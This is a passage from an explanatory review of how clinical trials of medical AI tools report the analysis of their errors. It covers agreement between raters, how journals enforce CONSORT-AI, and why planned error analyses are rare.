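Different readers may also rate the same paper differently. In the broader part of their analysis, Koçak and colleagues found that 28 of 33 reviews had used more than one reader, but only three of those 28 had measured how consistent the ratings were. Two reported high agreement between readers, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The third tested whether readers gave the same ratings a second time.

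Readers can have high overall agreement and still disagree about failure analysis. Two readers can both credit a paper with 26 of the 42 items but disagree about item 37, if they disagree in the other direction about another item. In one of the three reviews, agreement varied from item to item.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. They rated the 41 trials from Plana's review again, on the same 11 items about AI. The kappa between the two teams across all items was 0.65, which Luo, Li and colleagues describe as moderate. They concluded that Plana's team had made some mistakes.

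This does not necessarily cast much doubt on the finding that few trials analyse their errors, because kappa falls quickly when nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose that two teams each find an error analysis in three of the 41 trials, but only two of those trials are the same. The teams agree on 39 of the 41 trials, or 95%, yet their kappa is only 0.64. Each team would still conclude that 38 trials had no error analysis. However, Luo and colleagues do not give a separate kappa for this item, so the disagreement about it could be larger.

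They mainly wanted to find out whether language models could do the rating. The best of six models, a version of GPT-4, matched the ratings of Plana's team 86.5% of the time, but all six did poorly on the item about performance errors. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. This item can also confuse people, because the list printed in the paper accidentally drops the word "no", so that authors must justify doing an error analysis instead of not doing one.

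Ko and colleagues' two reviewers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 over all items, perhaps because the team had split each item into specific questions. They derived the questions from the guideline, but nobody has validated them independently. Reviewers who follow the same written rules can agree with each other and still be stricter or more lenient than the guideline's authors intended.

All of these reviews rely on what authors reported, and some teams may have examined every error but left the results out of the paper, for lack of space or because they used them only to improve the model. Ko and colleagues also looked at protocols and trial registrations for missing information, but Plana and colleagues did not ask authors for unpublished data. The share of teams that analyse their errors is therefore probably higher than the share that report doing so, but a hospital that has only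 the paper cannot use an unpublished analysis.

### Why so few studies report an analysis

One explanation is that journals rarely require error analysis. The 65 trials in Martindale's review appeared in 52 journals. In May 2023, two of these required CONSORT-AI, one recommended it, and 28 required the general CONSORT checklist. Only ten of the 65 papers mentioned using CONSORT-AI. Martindale and colleagues suggest that journals' submission systems could prompt authors for their study type and automatically send them the right checklist.

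It is uncertain how much this would help. Both trials in the journals that required CONSORT-AI met all of its items, but two trials are weak evidence. In the review of generative AI, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI met 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the others. Ko and colleagues found no significant difference for item 19, but with so few reports they could have missed a large one. Even if six of the nine had met the item, compared with 21 of the other 65, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

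Authors who want to comply with reporting guidelines may also not know how. CONSORT-AI lets them choose their own definition of a performance error, and CLAIM's item on error analysis is only a short phrase. Kale and colleagues write that researchers still have a poor understanding of how to analyse errors in clinical studies. Koçak and colleagues suggest that authors may lack knowledge, training or resources, or may consider some items irrelevant to their study. Neither team asked authors why they had left the analysis out, so these explanations are informed guesses.

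For some kinds of AI, errors are hard even to define. Martindale and colleagues had trouble rating trials of chatbots that provide therapy or counselling, because errors short of plain nonsense may be subtle and hard to verify. The problem has grown with language models. Of the 74 reports on generative AI, 33 tested tools that inform or educate people about their health and 14 tested tools for mental health support. Ko and colleagues recommend that a future version of CONSORT-AI name the types of error specific to generative AI. Studies that grade omissions and invented findings in written answers show that such errors can be classified, but the grading takes a lot of expert time.

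This difficulty cannot explain why trials of simpler tools do not include error analyses. Software that looks for growths in the bowel can miss one or mark healthy tissue, and both errors are easy to define. At least three of the trials in Plana's review measured how many growths doctors had missed during a colonoscopy. The researchers could have checked which of three problems, each with a different remedy, had caused each miss: the software had not marked the growth, the doctor had dismissed a correct mark, or the growth had never come into view.

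Trialists may have skipped this step because they can compare patients treated with and without the AI without knowing why it was wrong in a particular case. Some may also prefer not to draw attention to their product's mistakes. The reviews offer no good evidence on this. Zhong and colleagues found no link between a trial's success and its reporting of any item, but only two of their trials met the item on errors, so they had little chance of detecting a link for that item.

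The most practical explanation is that many teams never plan the analysis. Zhong and colleagues also read 21 protocols for trials in primary care, and only 5 (24%, confidence interval 8% to 47%) included a plan for identifying and analysing errors. A team that wants to review errors has to save the model's output for every patient, obtain a reliable reference diagnosis and reserve clinicians' time. If it has done none of this by the end of the trial, a journal's request for an error analysis comes too late. Funders and ethics committees see the protocol before the first patient enrols, so they are better placed than journals to insist on a plan.
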